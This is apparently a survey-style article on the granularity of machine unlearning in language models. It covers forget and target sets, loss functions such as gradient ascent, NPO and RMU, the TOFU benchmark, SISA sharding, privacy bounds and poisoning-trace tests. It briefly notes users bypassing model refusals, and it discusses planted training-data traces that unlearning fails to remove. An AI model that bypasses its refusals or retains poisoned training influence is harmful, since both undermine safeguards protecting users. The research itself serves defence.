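# Granularity in machine unlearning: forgetting single training examples, entities and fields of knowledge

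## What a model is asked to forget, and how unlearning works

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model to remove something it learned. Cao and Yang proposed the idea in 2015, and early work applied it mainly to classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories. Large language models made it more urgent. They train on trillions of words of web text and can then reproduce passages from it, answer questions about private people, and explain dangerous techniques. A developer can always delete the unwanted text and train again from scratch, but this often takes millions of dollars and weeks of computation, according to *FAME* (Savelli, La Quatra and colleagues, 2025). Most researchers therefore look for ways to alter the trained model that take less money and computation.

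Unlearning requests vary widely in scope. Suppose a newspaper profiles a fictional virologist, Ilka Morvand. The profile says she runs a laboratory in Tromsø, gives her phone number, and explains in two paragraphs how the bat virus she studies enters human cells. A company trains a language model on web text that includes the article, and later receives three unlearning requests.

The newspaper wants the article deleted on copyright grounds. Several other newspapers have already sued OpenAI and Microsoft over the use of their articles (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026, *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*). The newspaper can supply the exact text it wants removed.

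Morvand wants the model to forget everything about her, and European data protection law gives her an argument. Under Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation, as Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025) summarise it in *SoK*, people can ask for their personal data to be erased when the data are no longer necessary, when someone processed them unlawfully, or when the person withdraws consent. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, describe someone in almost exactly her position, a private individual who is mentioned in a single Wikipedia article and would rather not have a chatbot answer questions about them. They expect such requests to come from obscure people, and question what it would mean for a model to forget a former US president. Morvand could also ask for less, like the person in Savelli and colleagues' example who wants their contact details forgotten but their professional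 achievements left alone.

The third request comes from the company's own safety staff, who want the model to forget virology. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, argue for this kind of removal because developers usually train models to refuse dangerous questions, but users find prompts that get around the refusal. A model that lacks the knowledge cannot reveal it. They would keep general biology and remove only expert-level virology and reverse genetics (the reconstruction of viruses in the laboratory), because these are stepping stones to bioweapons. They also suggest that a developer could serve the altered model to the public and the original to approved users, including virology researchers, so Morvand might have access to a model that her neighbours cannot use.

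The article bears on all three requests, but deleting it fully answers only the newspaper's.

### The forget set and the target set

The standard formulation starts from the training data, $\mathcal{D}$. The *forget set*, $\mathcal{D}_f$, holds the examples that the unlearning algorithm is given to remove. The *retain set*, $\mathcal{D}_r$, holds the examples that developers use to preserve or test what the model should keep. In the textbook case, it is the rest of the training data, $\mathcal{D}_r = \mathcal{D} \setminus \mathcal{D}_f$. If $\mathcal{A}$ is the training procedure, the original model is $\mathcal{A}(\mathcal{D})$, and the *retrained reference*, $\mathcal{A}(\mathcal{D}_r)$, is a model trained the same way but without the forget set. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) defines the goal of unlearning as a model that behaves like the retrained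 reference. Stricter definitions, which come with formal guarantees, require the unlearned model to be statistically identical to the reference.

For a large language model, the retrained reference is mostly hypothetical. A company that could afford to build it would not need unlearning, and outside researchers seldom have the full training data. The reference is still useful as a standard because it defines what a correct response to the newspaper's request would be. It also assumes that someone can identify which records to leave out.

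The *target set* is all the information that unlearning should remove from the model, whether or not anyone can list it. The newspaper can list what it wants removed, because that is the same article the algorithm receives, provided the company also finds the copies that other websites carried. Nobody can list the target set for Morvand, because the model may have learned about her from conference programmes, a co-author's web page or a forum thread that misspells her name.

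Ma, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Entity-Level Unlearning for Large Language Models*, turned this gap into a definition. They write $S_T$ for the target set, all the knowledge about an entity that the model holds, and $S_F$ for the forget set, the particular examples that someone has assembled to stand for it. An unlearning method $H$ then changes the model's parameters $\theta$ using one set, while the evaluation $E$ uses the other:

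$$\theta_{t+1} \leftarrow H(\theta_t, S_F), \qquad \text{Score}_{\text{forget}} = E(\theta_{t+1}, S_T).$$

The algorithm works on the sample, but its success depends on the whole set. When $S_F = S_T$, the two are the same, so research on listed records did not need to distinguish them.

A second formulation starts from sentences instead of from the model's knowledge. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *From Domains to Instances*, separate a "real" forget set, made of text that actually occurs in the training data, from an "ideal" one that also contains every sentence carrying the same information. For a domain such as virology, they assume a function $\phi$ that assigns each piece of text to a subject. With $q_{\text{dom}}$ as the subject to be removed, the two sets are

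$$\mathcal{D}_f^{\text{real}} = \{x \in \mathcal{D} \mid \phi(x) = q_{\text{dom}}\},$$

$$\mathcal{D}_f^{\text{ideal}} = \mathcal{D}_f^{\text{real}} \cup \{x' \notin \mathcal{D} \mid \exists x \in \mathcal{D}_f^{\text{real}},\ x' \sim x\}.$$

The real set is all the training text about the subject. The ideal set adds any sentence $x'$ that never appeared in training but is equivalent in meaning ($\sim$) to one that did, such as a paraphrase or something that logically follows from it. For a single statement $q_{\text{inst}}$, the real set is the training examples that match it, $\{x \in \mathcal{D} \mid x = q_{\text{inst}}\}$, and the ideal set again adds the rewordings. So if the requester cares about the sentence's meaning, even a request to forget one sentence covers more than the matching training text. If the newspaper wanted the model to forget the news in its article as well as the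 wording, its forget set would also be incomplete.

The two formulations differ slightly in what they include. Each $x'$ in Xu and colleagues' ideal set derives from a single training example $x$, so the set has no obvious place for anything the model could infer only by combining two documents, such as Morvand's home address from a street name in one and a house number in the other. Ma and colleagues' $S_T$ would include the address if it is part of the model's knowledge, however the model acquired it. The weakness of $S_T$ is that nobody can write it down for a real person and a real model.

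With a domain, the difficulty starts earlier, because someone has to define its boundary before anyone can sample from it. The function $\phi$ has to classify the two paragraphs about cell entry in Morvand's profile as virology or journalism. Li and colleagues warn that misjudging what to unlearn leads the method to delete too little or too much. These failures are called *under-forgetting*, where a rephrased or indirect question still recovers the target, and *over-forgetting*, where knowledge outside the target suffers. Li and colleagues aimed to remove a whole distribution of hazardous knowledge using limited samples. For biology, they sampled papers from PubMed, an index of biomedical literature, and tested the model on multiple-choice questions that the unlearning algorithm never saw. The test was not fully independent of the sample, because the question writers had drawn on those same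 papers.

### From a request to a loss function

Whatever the request, the algorithm ends up with a pile of text. Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*, observe that developers usually turn a request about an entity into one about samples, by collecting or generating passages related to it. From there on most methods have the same form. They continue to train the model, but on a loss (the quantity that training tries to make small) with two parts:

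$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_f(\theta; \mathcal{D}_f) + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_r(\theta; \mathcal{D}_r).$$

The forget loss $\mathcal{L}_f$ falls as the model gets worse on the forget set. The retain loss $\mathcal{L}_r$ falls as the model does better on the retain set, or stays closer to its old behaviour there, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this loss. Methods differ mainly in the forget loss, and four of them recur in the literature.

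**Gradient ascent** runs training backwards. Ordinary training raises $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, the probability that the model with parameters $\theta$ gives to the text $y$ after the prompt $x$. Gradient ascent lowers it, by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_f}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right],$$

where $\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_f}$ is the average over the forget set. It makes the forget text steadily less likely, and has no point at which to stop. The logarithm of a probability can fall without limit, and Zhang and colleagues show on a simple classifier that an example the model has already forgotten goes on pushing the parameters about as hard as ever. In their tests on language models the result was what they call catastrophic collapse. Forgetting improved for a short while, then the model's general ability fell to nothing and its answers turned to gibberish.

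**Gradient difference** adds ordinary training on the retain set as a counterweight. In the form that Maini and colleagues use, with the two parts weighted equally, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GD}} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_f}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_r}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right].$$

Gradient difference makes the forget text less likely, while a second term in the loss, the retain term, keeps the probability of the retain text high. Gradient ascent on the forget text is still unbounded, but the retain term now counteracts it. Many methods use a variant of the retain term that penalises any drift from the original model's predictions on the retain set.

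**Negative preference optimisation**, or NPO, changes the push itself. Zhang and colleagues took a method that trains models on pairs of answers, one that people preferred and one that they rejected, and dropped the preferred answers. With $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the model before unlearning, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\, \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_f}\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right].$$

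NPO makes the forget text less likely, as gradient ascent does, but eases off on each example as the model loses it. Let $r$ be the ratio in the inner brackets, the probability of the answer now divided by its probability at the start. Differentiating the loss shows that each example's gradient is the one from gradient ascent multiplied by $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$. At the start $r = 1$ and the factor is 1, so the two methods begin identically. With $\beta = 1$, the factor falls to 18% when an answer has become ten times less likely, and to 2% when it has become a hundred times less likely. A smaller $\beta$ weakens this effect. At $\beta = 0.1$ the factor is still 77% after the hundredfold drop, and as $\beta$ approaches zero NPO turns back into gradient ascent. Zhang and colleagues prove, in a simplified setting, that the model moves towards collapse exponentially more slowly under NPO. This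 result concerns stability, and doesn't show whether the model has forgotten anything beyond the examples it trained on.

**Representation misdirection for unlearning**, or RMU, leaves the output probabilities alone and works on activations, the lists of numbers that a network computes at each layer on its way from prompt to answer. Write $M_\theta^{(\ell)}(x)$ for the activations at layer $\ell$ on text $x$, and $\theta_0$ for the original parameters. The loss, in the form that *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) gives, is

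$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RMU}} = \left\| M_\theta^{(\ell)}(x_f) - c\,\mathbf{u} \right\|^2 + \lambda \left\| M_\theta^{(\ell)}(x_r) - M_{\theta_0}^{(\ell)}(x_r) \right\|^2,$$

with $x_f$ from the forget set and $x_r$ from the retain set. The vector $\mathbf{u}$ has length one and a direction picked at random before training starts. According to *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), its entries come from a uniform draw between 0 and 1, and the number $c$ sets how far out the destination lies. RMU drives the activations on all forget text towards one meaningless point, while the second term holds activations on retain text where they were. Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk (2026), in *Forget What Comes Next*, illustrate the effect with a fictitious man whose father was a florist and whose mother was a game developer. If every token about the family arrives at the same point, the later layers see no difference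 between the two parents and can only answer both questions alike. The same flattening can take neighbouring knowledge with it.

The direction can also be meaningful. In CUT, an earlier method, Li and colleagues computed it from the difference between the model's activations for "You are a novice at" a topic and "You are an expert at" that topic, then pushed the activations for hazardous text in that direction.

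Ren and colleagues class gradient ascent, gradient difference and NPO as methods meant to remove knowledge, and RMU as a method meant to suppress knowledge that may remain inside the model. They add that a growing body of findings suggests the first group also often suppresses knowledge rather than removing it. For granularity, it matters more that none of these losses contains $S_T$. They are defined on the forget set and the retain set, so any removal of the rest of the target is a side effect.

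### TOFU, a benchmark with invented people

Measuring that side effect requires a target set that someone can write down. Maini and colleagues built one from invented people. Their benchmark, TOFU (Task of Fictitious Unlearning), has 200 fictitious authors with 20 question-answer pairs each, 4,000 pairs in all. A typical question asks what genre Carmen Montenegro mostly writes in, and the answer is historical fiction. The language model GPT-4 wrote the pairs from assigned attributes such as birthplace, birth year, genre and parents' occupations. In a trial run without assigned attributes, GPT-4 gave most of its authors birth years between 1970 and 1980 and repeatedly used words such as "echoes", "shadows", "tides" and "whispers" in their book titles.

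In a TOFU experiment, researchers take an existing model, which cannot have seen the fictitious authors before, and fine-tune it (train it a little further) on all 4,000 pairs. They then apply an unlearning method to remove 2, 10 or 20 of the authors, which is 1%, 5% or 10% of the data. The other fictitious authors form the retain set, and two further sets of questions, on real authors and on general world facts, test for damage to less closely related knowledge. Because the fictitious authors appear only in the fine-tuning data, researchers can produce the retrained reference with relatively little compute by repeating just the fine-tuning without the removed authors. TOFU's main score for forgetting is a statistical comparison between the unlearned model and this reference.

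TOFU supplies the data to feed to the algorithm. Maini and colleagues acknowledge that this removes a difficulty of real requests, since somebody handling Morvand's request must first find the data.

Ma and colleagues tested five unlearning methods on TOFU authors with two kinds of forget set. The first was the author's true 20 pairs, so that $S_F = S_T$. The second was 20 pairs built using only the model and the author's name. The model generated questions about the author, answered them, and judged its own answers several times, and only the pairs it consistently endorsed were kept. The test used the true pairs in both conditions. Before unlearning, their version of Llama-2-7B, a small open model from Meta, picked the correct answer from among altered ones 65.5% of the time. Gradient ascent reduced this to 22.5% with the true pairs, but only to about 43% with the self-generated pairs. For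 NPO with a retain term, the figures were about 32% and 53%. Both forget sets were the same size, so the difference comes from what they covered. The exception was training the model to reply "I don't know", which gave roughly 51% with either set, but this method removed rather little even with the true pairs.

### What to call the levels

Researchers disagree about what kind of unlearning TOFU tests. Maini and colleagues describe their aim as "entity level" forgetting, since the model should lose everything about a set of people, and reserve "instance level" for forgetting the answer to one question about a person. In December 2025, Savelli and colleagues listed it as a limitation that TOFU supports only entity-level unlearning. *Consistency-Aware Editing for Entity-level Unlearning in Language Models* (2026) and *From Anchors to Supervision* (2026) also classify it as entity-level. But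 in January 2026, Xu and colleagues used TOFU as their test case for instance-level forgetting, the removal of specific statements, and traced that notion to the TOFU paper itself.

Each camp describes a real feature of TOFU. Savelli and colleagues base their description on the request, which is to forget a whole person. Xu and colleagues base theirs on the data, which are 20 fixed statements about that person. A method can do well on these statements one at a time without ever treating the person as a unit.

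Other labels are also used inconsistently. Harry Potter is an entity for Ma and colleagues but a domain for Xu and colleagues. Qiu and colleagues use "entity" for books, biases and even capabilities, and call everything smaller "sample-level". *Neuralyzing the Trace* (2026) treats each TOFU author as a "concept", but acknowledges that other uses may need a document, a fact or a single sample as the unit. "Instance-level" causes the most confusion because it can mean either a particular training text or a particular fact, and a model can forget one while retaining the other.

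Four levels, defined by what the requester wants gone, keep these apart.

| Level | What should go | In the invented case | How the forget set relates to the target set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record-level | The influence of particular training examples | The newspaper's article | The same, once someone has found every copy |
| Fact-level | One statement, however anyone words it | Morvand's phone number | The target also includes every rewording |
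| Entity-level | Everything the model knows about one person, organisation, character or other named thing | Morvand | A sample from a target that nobody can list in advance |
| Domain-level | Knowledge of a subject area whose contents nobody can list in full | Expert virology | A sample, from a target whose edges are themselves in dispute |

Under this classification, TOFU tests entity-level unlearning in the unusual case where the target set is available. Xu and colleagues formalise a request as instance-level, but it is fact-level here because their ideal set includes paraphrases. Savelli and colleagues' own benchmark, FAME, covers two levels with 1,000 fictional biographies in five languages. One split removes whole people, and another removes some of a person's 20 facts and keeps the rest. A request to forget Harry Potter can fall at three levels, depending on what the requester wants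 forgotten. A publisher who wants the text of the novels removed is making a record-level request. A request to forget the character is entity-level, and a request to forget the whole wizarding world is domain-level.

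## The view that unlearning means deleting training records

The oldest view is that unlearning means undoing the effect of particular training records, as in the newspaper's request. An engineer can find these records by searching the training data for matching text. Unlearning succeeds if the resulting model matches the retrained reference, a model trained without those records. Researchers can check claims of success by running experiments in which they know exactly which records were used in training. Requests to forget an entity or a field of knowledge have no standard this precise.

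Training involves chance. A run starts from random parameters and takes the data in random order, so two runs on the same records produce different models. Exact unlearning therefore compares distributions over models. If $\mathcal{U}$ is the unlearning procedure, it is exact when

$$\mathcal{U}(\mathcal{A}(\mathcal{D}), \mathcal{D}_f) \overset{d}{=} \mathcal{A}(\mathcal{D} \setminus \mathcal{D}_f),$$

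where $\overset{d}{=}$ means that the two sides are equally likely to produce any given model. Xu and colleagues, in their survey, point out that agreement on a finite set of prompts does not establish this. The condition is much stronger. If it holds, then no question, attack or inspection of the parameters can distinguish unlearning from retraining.

### From running totals to shards

Exact deletion takes little computation for simple models. *A Review on Machine Unlearning* (2024) describes Cao and Yang's original method, which updates a small number of sums. For example, if a spam filter only counts how often each word occurs in spam, an engineer can remove one email's influence by subtracting its words from the totals and recomputing the filter. The result is the same as if the email had never arrived.

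Most models cannot be reduced to sums. In *Making AI Forget You*, Ginart, Guan and colleagues (2019) posed the general problem of deleting individual data points efficiently, and observed that for many standard models the only complete solution was to retrain from scratch. They developed two more efficient algorithms for k-means clustering, which sorts data into groups around a chosen number of centres. These made deletion more than 100 times as efficient on average across six datasets, and produced clusters of about the same quality as the standard method.

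Neural networks are harder because each training step starts from parameters that all the earlier records have shaped. One record's influence runs through every later update, and there is no total to subtract it from. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, dealt with this by limiting in advance how far the influence can spread. Their scheme is called SISA, for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated. It works as follows, as *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* (2022) and *To Be Forgotten or To Be Fair* (2023) also set out:

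1. The developer splits the training data into shards of roughly equal size, with each record in exactly one shard.
2. The developer trains a separate model on each shard. These models never exchange updates, so a record can influence only its own shard's model.
3. Each shard consists of slices. Its model trains on the first slice, then on the first two, and so on, and the developer saves the parameters before adding each new slice.
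4. To answer a query, every model makes a prediction and the system combines them, for instance by majority vote.
5. When a deletion request arrives, the developer finds the record's shard and slice, loads the parameters saved just before that slice, and repeats the training from there without the record.

The result is exact because the developer retrains, only on less data. With 20 shards and training time proportional to the amount of data, one deletion takes at most a twentieth as long as a full retraining, and less if the record is in a late slice.

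*Efficient Knowledge Deletion from Trained Models through Layer-wise Partial Machine Unlearning* (2024) notes that SISA saves much less retraining when many records have to be deleted at once. Fifty records scattered at random would fall in about 18 of the 20 shards on average, so if 50 websites had carried the newspaper's article, deleting every copy would mean retraining nearly everything. A developer who can predict which records people will want removed can put them in a few shards, but has to recognise the copies before training begins. SISA also produces a collection of weaker models, each trained on a fraction of the data, which is a serious drawback for a language model whose abilities depend on training one network on as much text as possible.

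### Approximate guarantees and groups of records

Approximate unlearning permits a small gap between the two distributions. Its usual form has two parameters, $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$. For every set $W$ of possible models,

$$\Pr[\mathcal{U}(\mathcal{A}(\mathcal{D}), \mathcal{D}_f) \in W] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[\mathcal{A}(\mathcal{D} \setminus \mathcal{D}_f) \in W] + \delta,$$

and the same must hold with the two probabilities swapped. Here $\varepsilon$ limits the ratio between the probabilities, and $\delta$ is a small allowance for cases that break the limit. When both are zero, unlearning is exact. When $\delta = 0$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, no outcome is more than $e^{0.1} \approx 1.1$ times as likely under one procedure as under the other. Suppose an auditor thinks it equally likely that the company unlearned the article or retrained without it. Whatever the auditor does with the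 model, the evidence can raise either probability only from 50% to 52.5%.

One way to get such a guarantee is to prepare for deletion during training. *Differential privacy* is a family of training methods, usually based on added noise, in which adding or removing any one record barely changes the distribution over models. A model trained this way with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ meets the approximate definition for a single record before anyone requests a deletion.

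The guarantee weakens when a request covers several records. Imagine taking 50 records out of the training data one at a time. Each removal can change the probability of an outcome by a factor of $e^{0.1}$, and the factors multiply:

$$\Pr[\mathcal{A}(\mathcal{D}) \in W] \le \left(e^{0.1}\right)^{50} \Pr[\mathcal{A}(\mathcal{D} \setminus \mathcal{D}_f) \in W] = e^{5} \Pr[\mathcal{A}(\mathcal{D} \setminus \mathcal{D}_f) \in W].$$

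This rule is called *group privacy*. For the group of 50, $\varepsilon$ is 5, and the bound on the likelihood ratio rises from about 1.1 to about 148. The auditor who began at 50% could end above 99%. A nonzero $\delta$ also grows, by a factor of about 1,400 here.

The bound describes the worst case, and the combined effect of 50 unrelated records may fall far below it. Fifty copies of one article are more likely to approach it, because they all push the model in the same direction. Exact unlearning avoids this problem because its $\varepsilon$ is zero for any number of records, and so does a method with a proof that covers the whole batch directly. But a company that promises only $\varepsilon = 0.1$ per record guarantees very little to somebody who appears in 50 of them.

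In *Remember What You Want to Forget*, Sekhari, Acharya and colleagues (2021) studied *deletion capacity*, the number of records a model can lose before it becomes inaccurate on new data. *Hessian-Free Online Certified Unlearning* (2024) restates this as the largest number of records that an algorithm can remove under an $(\varepsilon, \delta)$ guarantee while keeping the expected error on new data within a fixed margin of the best achievable. With $n$ training records and $d$ parameters, Sekhari and colleagues give an algorithm that can delete on the order of $n/d^{1/4}$ records, while differentially private training by itself guarantees only about $n/d^{1/2}$. For a million records and 10,000 parameters, ignoring constants, that is 100,000 deletions against 10,000. The algorithm can delete more because it uses the records in the deletion request, which private training alone does not.

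Later work tightened these results. Huang and Canonne (2023), in *Tight Bounds for Machine Unlearning via Differential Privacy*, determined exactly how much private training can achieve. *The Utility and Complexity of in- and out-of-Distribution Machine Unlearning* (2024) gives a method whose deletion capacity does not shrink as $d$ grows, provided the deleted records come from the same distribution as the rest.

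None of these figures applies to a language model. Sekhari and colleagues assume that the training records are independent draws from one distribution and that the loss is convex, which means that any minimum training finds is the lowest possible. *Algorithms that Approximate Data Removal* (2022) restates their bounds with two further conditions, that the loss curves upwards everywhere by at least a set amount and that its slope stays limited. The loss of a deep network is not convex. Sekhari and colleagues' algorithm also needs memory proportional to $d^2$, where $d$ is the number of parameters, according to *The Utility and Complexity of in- and out-of-Distribution Machine Unlearning*. For a model with seven billion parameters, that is about $5 \times 10^{19}$ numbers.

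Theorists also disagree about whether retraining is the right standard. Lu, Sekhari and Sridharan (2025), in *System-Aware Unlearning Algorithms*, consider it too strict because it protects against an attacker who holds all the remaining training data. They propose protecting only against someone who obtains what the system has stored. Under this standard, a system that learns from a small selection of its records has less to delete, and they give an exact unlearning algorithm for linear classification that works this way.

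*Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (Radić, Singhal and Sanyal, 2026) studies algorithms that receive only the trained model and the records to forget. It shows that such algorithms sometimes cannot match the retrained reference, because different datasets can produce the same model and yet require different models after the same deletion. For example, suppose a model stores only the median of its data. The datasets {1, 5, 6} and {4, 5, 9} both give 5. Without the 5, the first should give 3.5 and the second 6.5, but an algorithm given only the stored median and the deletion request cannot determine which is correct. Radić and colleagues conclude that a model built for this kind of deletion may have to retain more about its training data than an ordinarily trained model does. The first unlearning methods for text in language models also received only the trained model and the records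 to forget.

### Forgetting text in language models

Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*, believed they were the first to make a language model unlearn specific sequences of text. They used plain gradient ascent, with no retain set, on three GPT-Neo models that are tiny by today's standards. The models had trained on the Pile, an 825-gigabyte text collection, and the sequences to forget came from a public set of 15,000 Pile excerpts, each 200 tokens long, that researchers had found fairly easy to extract. (A token is a word or part of one.)

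Two scores measured verbatim memorisation, the ability to reproduce training text word for word. *Memorisation accuracy* is the share of positions at which the model's top prediction is the true next token. *Extraction likelihood* is closer to an attack. The tester gives the model the first part of a sequence, lets it continue, and repeats this for every possible cut:

$$\text{EL}_n(x) = \frac{1}{T-n} \sum_{t=1}^{T-n} \text{Overlap}_n\big(f_\theta(x_{<t}),\, x_{\ge t}\big).$$

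Here $T$ is the sequence length, $f_\theta(x_{<t})$ is the model's continuation, and $\text{Overlap}_n$ is the share of $n$-token runs in that continuation that also occur in the true one. Jang and colleagues set $n$ to 10.

They had no retrained model to compare against, so they used unseen text instead. A sequence counted as forgotten once its extraction likelihood and memorisation accuracy both fell to the model's averages on 10,000 sequences it had not trained on. For the middle-sized model, these averages were 5.7% and 33.3% respectively. The average memorisation accuracy is well above zero because a model can predict much of any text it has never seen. When forgetting several sequences together, they compared the group's average scores with these thresholds.

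With 32 sequences at a time, averaged over five random draws, unlearning changed the models as follows.

| Model size (parameters) | Extraction likelihood | Memorisation accuracy | Average accuracy, nine benchmarks | Average dialogue score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 30.9% → 1.0% | 77.4% → 27.4% | 43.4% → 39.9% | 9.4 → 2.6 |
| 1.3 billion | 67.6% → 1.9% | 92.2% → 30.4% | 49.8% → 49.7% | 11.5 → 8.5 |
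| 2.7 billion | 70.4% → 1.6% | 93.4% → 31.0% | 52.3% → 51.9% | 11.5 → 11.1 |

The largest model lost very little. But when Jang and colleagues made the models forget 128 sequences at once, benchmark accuracy dropped substantially at every size. Forgetting the same sequences in four successive groups of 32 avoided nearly all of that drop. The later groups took much less training to forget than the first, so some of the effect had already spread to text the algorithm had not yet processed.

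The loss in accuracy also depended on the kind of text. With eight sequences and a fixed amount of unlearning, forgetting emails from the Enron collection lowered the 1.3-billion-parameter model's benchmark accuracy by 0.4 percentage points, while forgetting background sections of patents lowered it by 4.5. This suggests that two unlearning requests of the same length can reduce the model's accuracy for other users by very different amounts.

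Bărbulescu and Triantafillou (2024), in *To Each (Textual Sequence) Its Own*, objected to judging unlearning by averages. They ran gradient ascent on 32 extractable sequences until the average memorisation accuracy met the 33% threshold. Five sequences still scored above 60%, but eight had fallen below 10%, which brought the average down. If each text had belonged to a different publisher, the model's developer could have reported success to all 32 while the model still predicted most of the tokens in five publishers' texts.

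Very low scores are also a problem, because if a model does far worse on a passage than on ordinary unseen text, an observer can infer that somebody tried to remove it. Bărbulescu and Triantafillou built an attack to exploit such irregularities. They therefore count as a failure every sequence that scores below 15% or above 60% after unlearning. In each round, their *selective gradient ascent* trains only on the sequences above a set limit, then measures all the sequences again. If none is above the limit but the average is still too high, it continues with the most memorised ones. With 16 sequences and the 2.7-billion-parameter model, ordinary gradient ascent left an average of seven outside the range, and the selective version left 0.8. The count includes both kinds of failure, so we can't tell from it how many of the seven were still extractable.

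Forgetting the sequences one at a time would not achieve the same thing, in their view. Sequences share phrases, so unlearning one by gradient ascent changes the scores of others. Even listed records are therefore not fully separate, and the result depends on the order in which they are unlearned.

### Testing for a planted trace

A low memorisation score shows that the model no longer recites a text, but exact unlearning must remove every trace of the record, including traces that never appear in the output. The usual test for such traces is *membership inference*, which tries to tell from a model's behaviour whether a given record was in its training data. In the simplest version, the tester guesses that the record was in the training data if the model's loss on it is below some threshold. Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*,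 found that most unlearning methods look good on this test, mainly because the test is weak. Stronger versions require hundreds of extra models for comparison.

Their solution was to plant a trace that would be easy to find. They chose 1.5% of the training examples and added random Gaussian noise $\xi_z$ to each chosen example $z$, keeping a copy of the noise. Such noise is too small and too random to affect accuracy much, but training on it leaves a mark in the parameters. They then gave the unlearning algorithm all the altered examples as its forget set. Finally, they took the clean version of each example and computed the gradient $g_z$ of the model's loss with respect to the input, which is the direction in which a small change to the input would raise the loss fastest. The test statistic measures how well this direction lines up with the stored noise:

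$$I_z = \frac{\langle g_z, \xi_z \rangle}{\sigma \, \| g_z \|},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise. If the model has never encountered the noise, $I_z$ follows a standard normal distribution, with an average of zero. If a trace remains, the average is above zero. A tester needs only one training run, and knows what perfect forgetting looks like without building a retrained reference. Since the noise has nothing to do with the content of the example, the model also cannot have picked it up from some other source.

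Pawelczyk and colleagues tested eight methods on an image classifier and on GPT-2, a small language model that they had trained to classify film reviews. They allowed each method up to a tenth of the original training computation. The methods included gradient ascent, gradient ascent combined with ordinary training on the remaining data, continued training on the remaining data alone (with and without added noise), and retraining only the last few layers. None removed the trace completely while matching the accuracy of a retrained model. Partial successes on one model did not carry over to the other. Gradient ascent weakened the trace in the image classifier but not in GPT-2. Continued training with added noise weakened it in GPT-2, but increasing the number of steps reduced accuracy by about 10%.

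Other kinds of planted data gave different rankings. When the altered images were designed to lower the classifier's overall accuracy, further training on clean data raised accuracy from 81.7% to 87.7%, close to the 89.2% that retraining achieved. This method generally failed against the Gaussian noise and against examples designed to make the model misclassify one chosen image.

Experiments on simpler models suggested two reasons for the failures. Altered examples move the parameters further than ordinary ones do, so a small amount of computation may not be enough to undo the change. They also move the parameters almost at right angles to the updates from clean data, so further training on clean data does little to reverse the shift.

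The first reason limits what the test shows about ordinary requests, because if planted examples are harder to remove than typical ones, a method that fails here could still do reasonably well on a newspaper article. The failures do refute any claim that these methods approximate retraining for whatever records they receive. *The Unseen Threat* (2026) reports a related gap without any planted data. Models that appeared indistinguishable from retrained ones still recognised slightly altered versions of the forgotten examples more often than retrained models did. Exact unlearning would rule out this gap because it produces the same distribution over models as retraining, and therefore the same behaviour on every input, but an approximate guarantee allows it.

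After Pawelczyk and colleagues' experiments, Shkabrii and colleagues reported a method, PINT, that passes the Gaussian test. They also tried it on personal, copyrighted and hazardous material. PINT targets the internal representations from which the model predicts each next token. It trains the model so that its representations of the forget set contain as little information as possible about the tokens that follow, while its representations of retain text stay the same.

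They applied it to a model with 2.7 billion parameters that Bordt and Pawelczyk had trained from scratch on 210 billion tokens. During that training, noise had gone into 51,200 sequences, added to the lists of numbers that represent the input tokens. Shkabrii and colleagues tried to unlearn 48 of these, all from the last tenth of training, where the trace is strongest. They scored the result as

$$\text{Detectability} = \frac{2}{48} \sum_{i=1}^{48} \Phi(I_i) - 1,$$

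where $\Phi(I_i)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $I_i$. A score of 0 means that the test cannot tell the planted noise from fresh noise.

PINT reached a score of 0 while keeping 91% of the model's utility. The best of six other methods, which included gradient ascent, gradient difference, NPO and RMU, kept 63%. Utility here is the original model's perplexity on clean text (a measure of how poorly it predicts that text) divided by the unlearned model's. Perplexity therefore rose by about 10% with PINT and by about 59% with the best alternative. This is a large improvement on the earlier results, though passing one statistical test is a weaker result than matching a retrained model's distribution. The score is also an average over 48 sequences, so Bărbulescu and Triantafillou's objection applies: sequences that fall below zero could offset a few with a clear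 trace.

In all of these experiments, the algorithm receives a complete list of the records to remove. Goel and colleagues (2024) tested incomplete lists in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*. They manipulated 1% of a training set, then retrained without the manipulated records they had identified. The harmful effect remained even when they had identified 80% of them. Selective synaptic dampening, an approximate method that weakens the parameters that matter most to the forget set, could remove the effect of one type of manipulation when only 10% of the manipulated records were listed. So if the engineer misses some copies of the newspaper's article, perfectly deleting the others may leave the model much as it was, and a cruder method whose effects extend beyond the listed records may work better.

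### When one deletion exposes another record

Deleting some people's records can also make other people's easier to detect. Carlini, Papernot and colleagues demonstrated this in *The Privacy Onion Effect* (2022), using a standard set of 50,000 small photographs. They first measured how vulnerable each photograph was to membership inference, training 200,000 models to get stable estimates. When set to wrongly flag only one in 10,000 photographs from outside the training set, the attack correctly identified 1.5% of those inside. Nearly all of these were among the 5,000 most exposed photographs, which were mostly unusual or mislabelled. The attack identified just 0.1% of the other 45,000.

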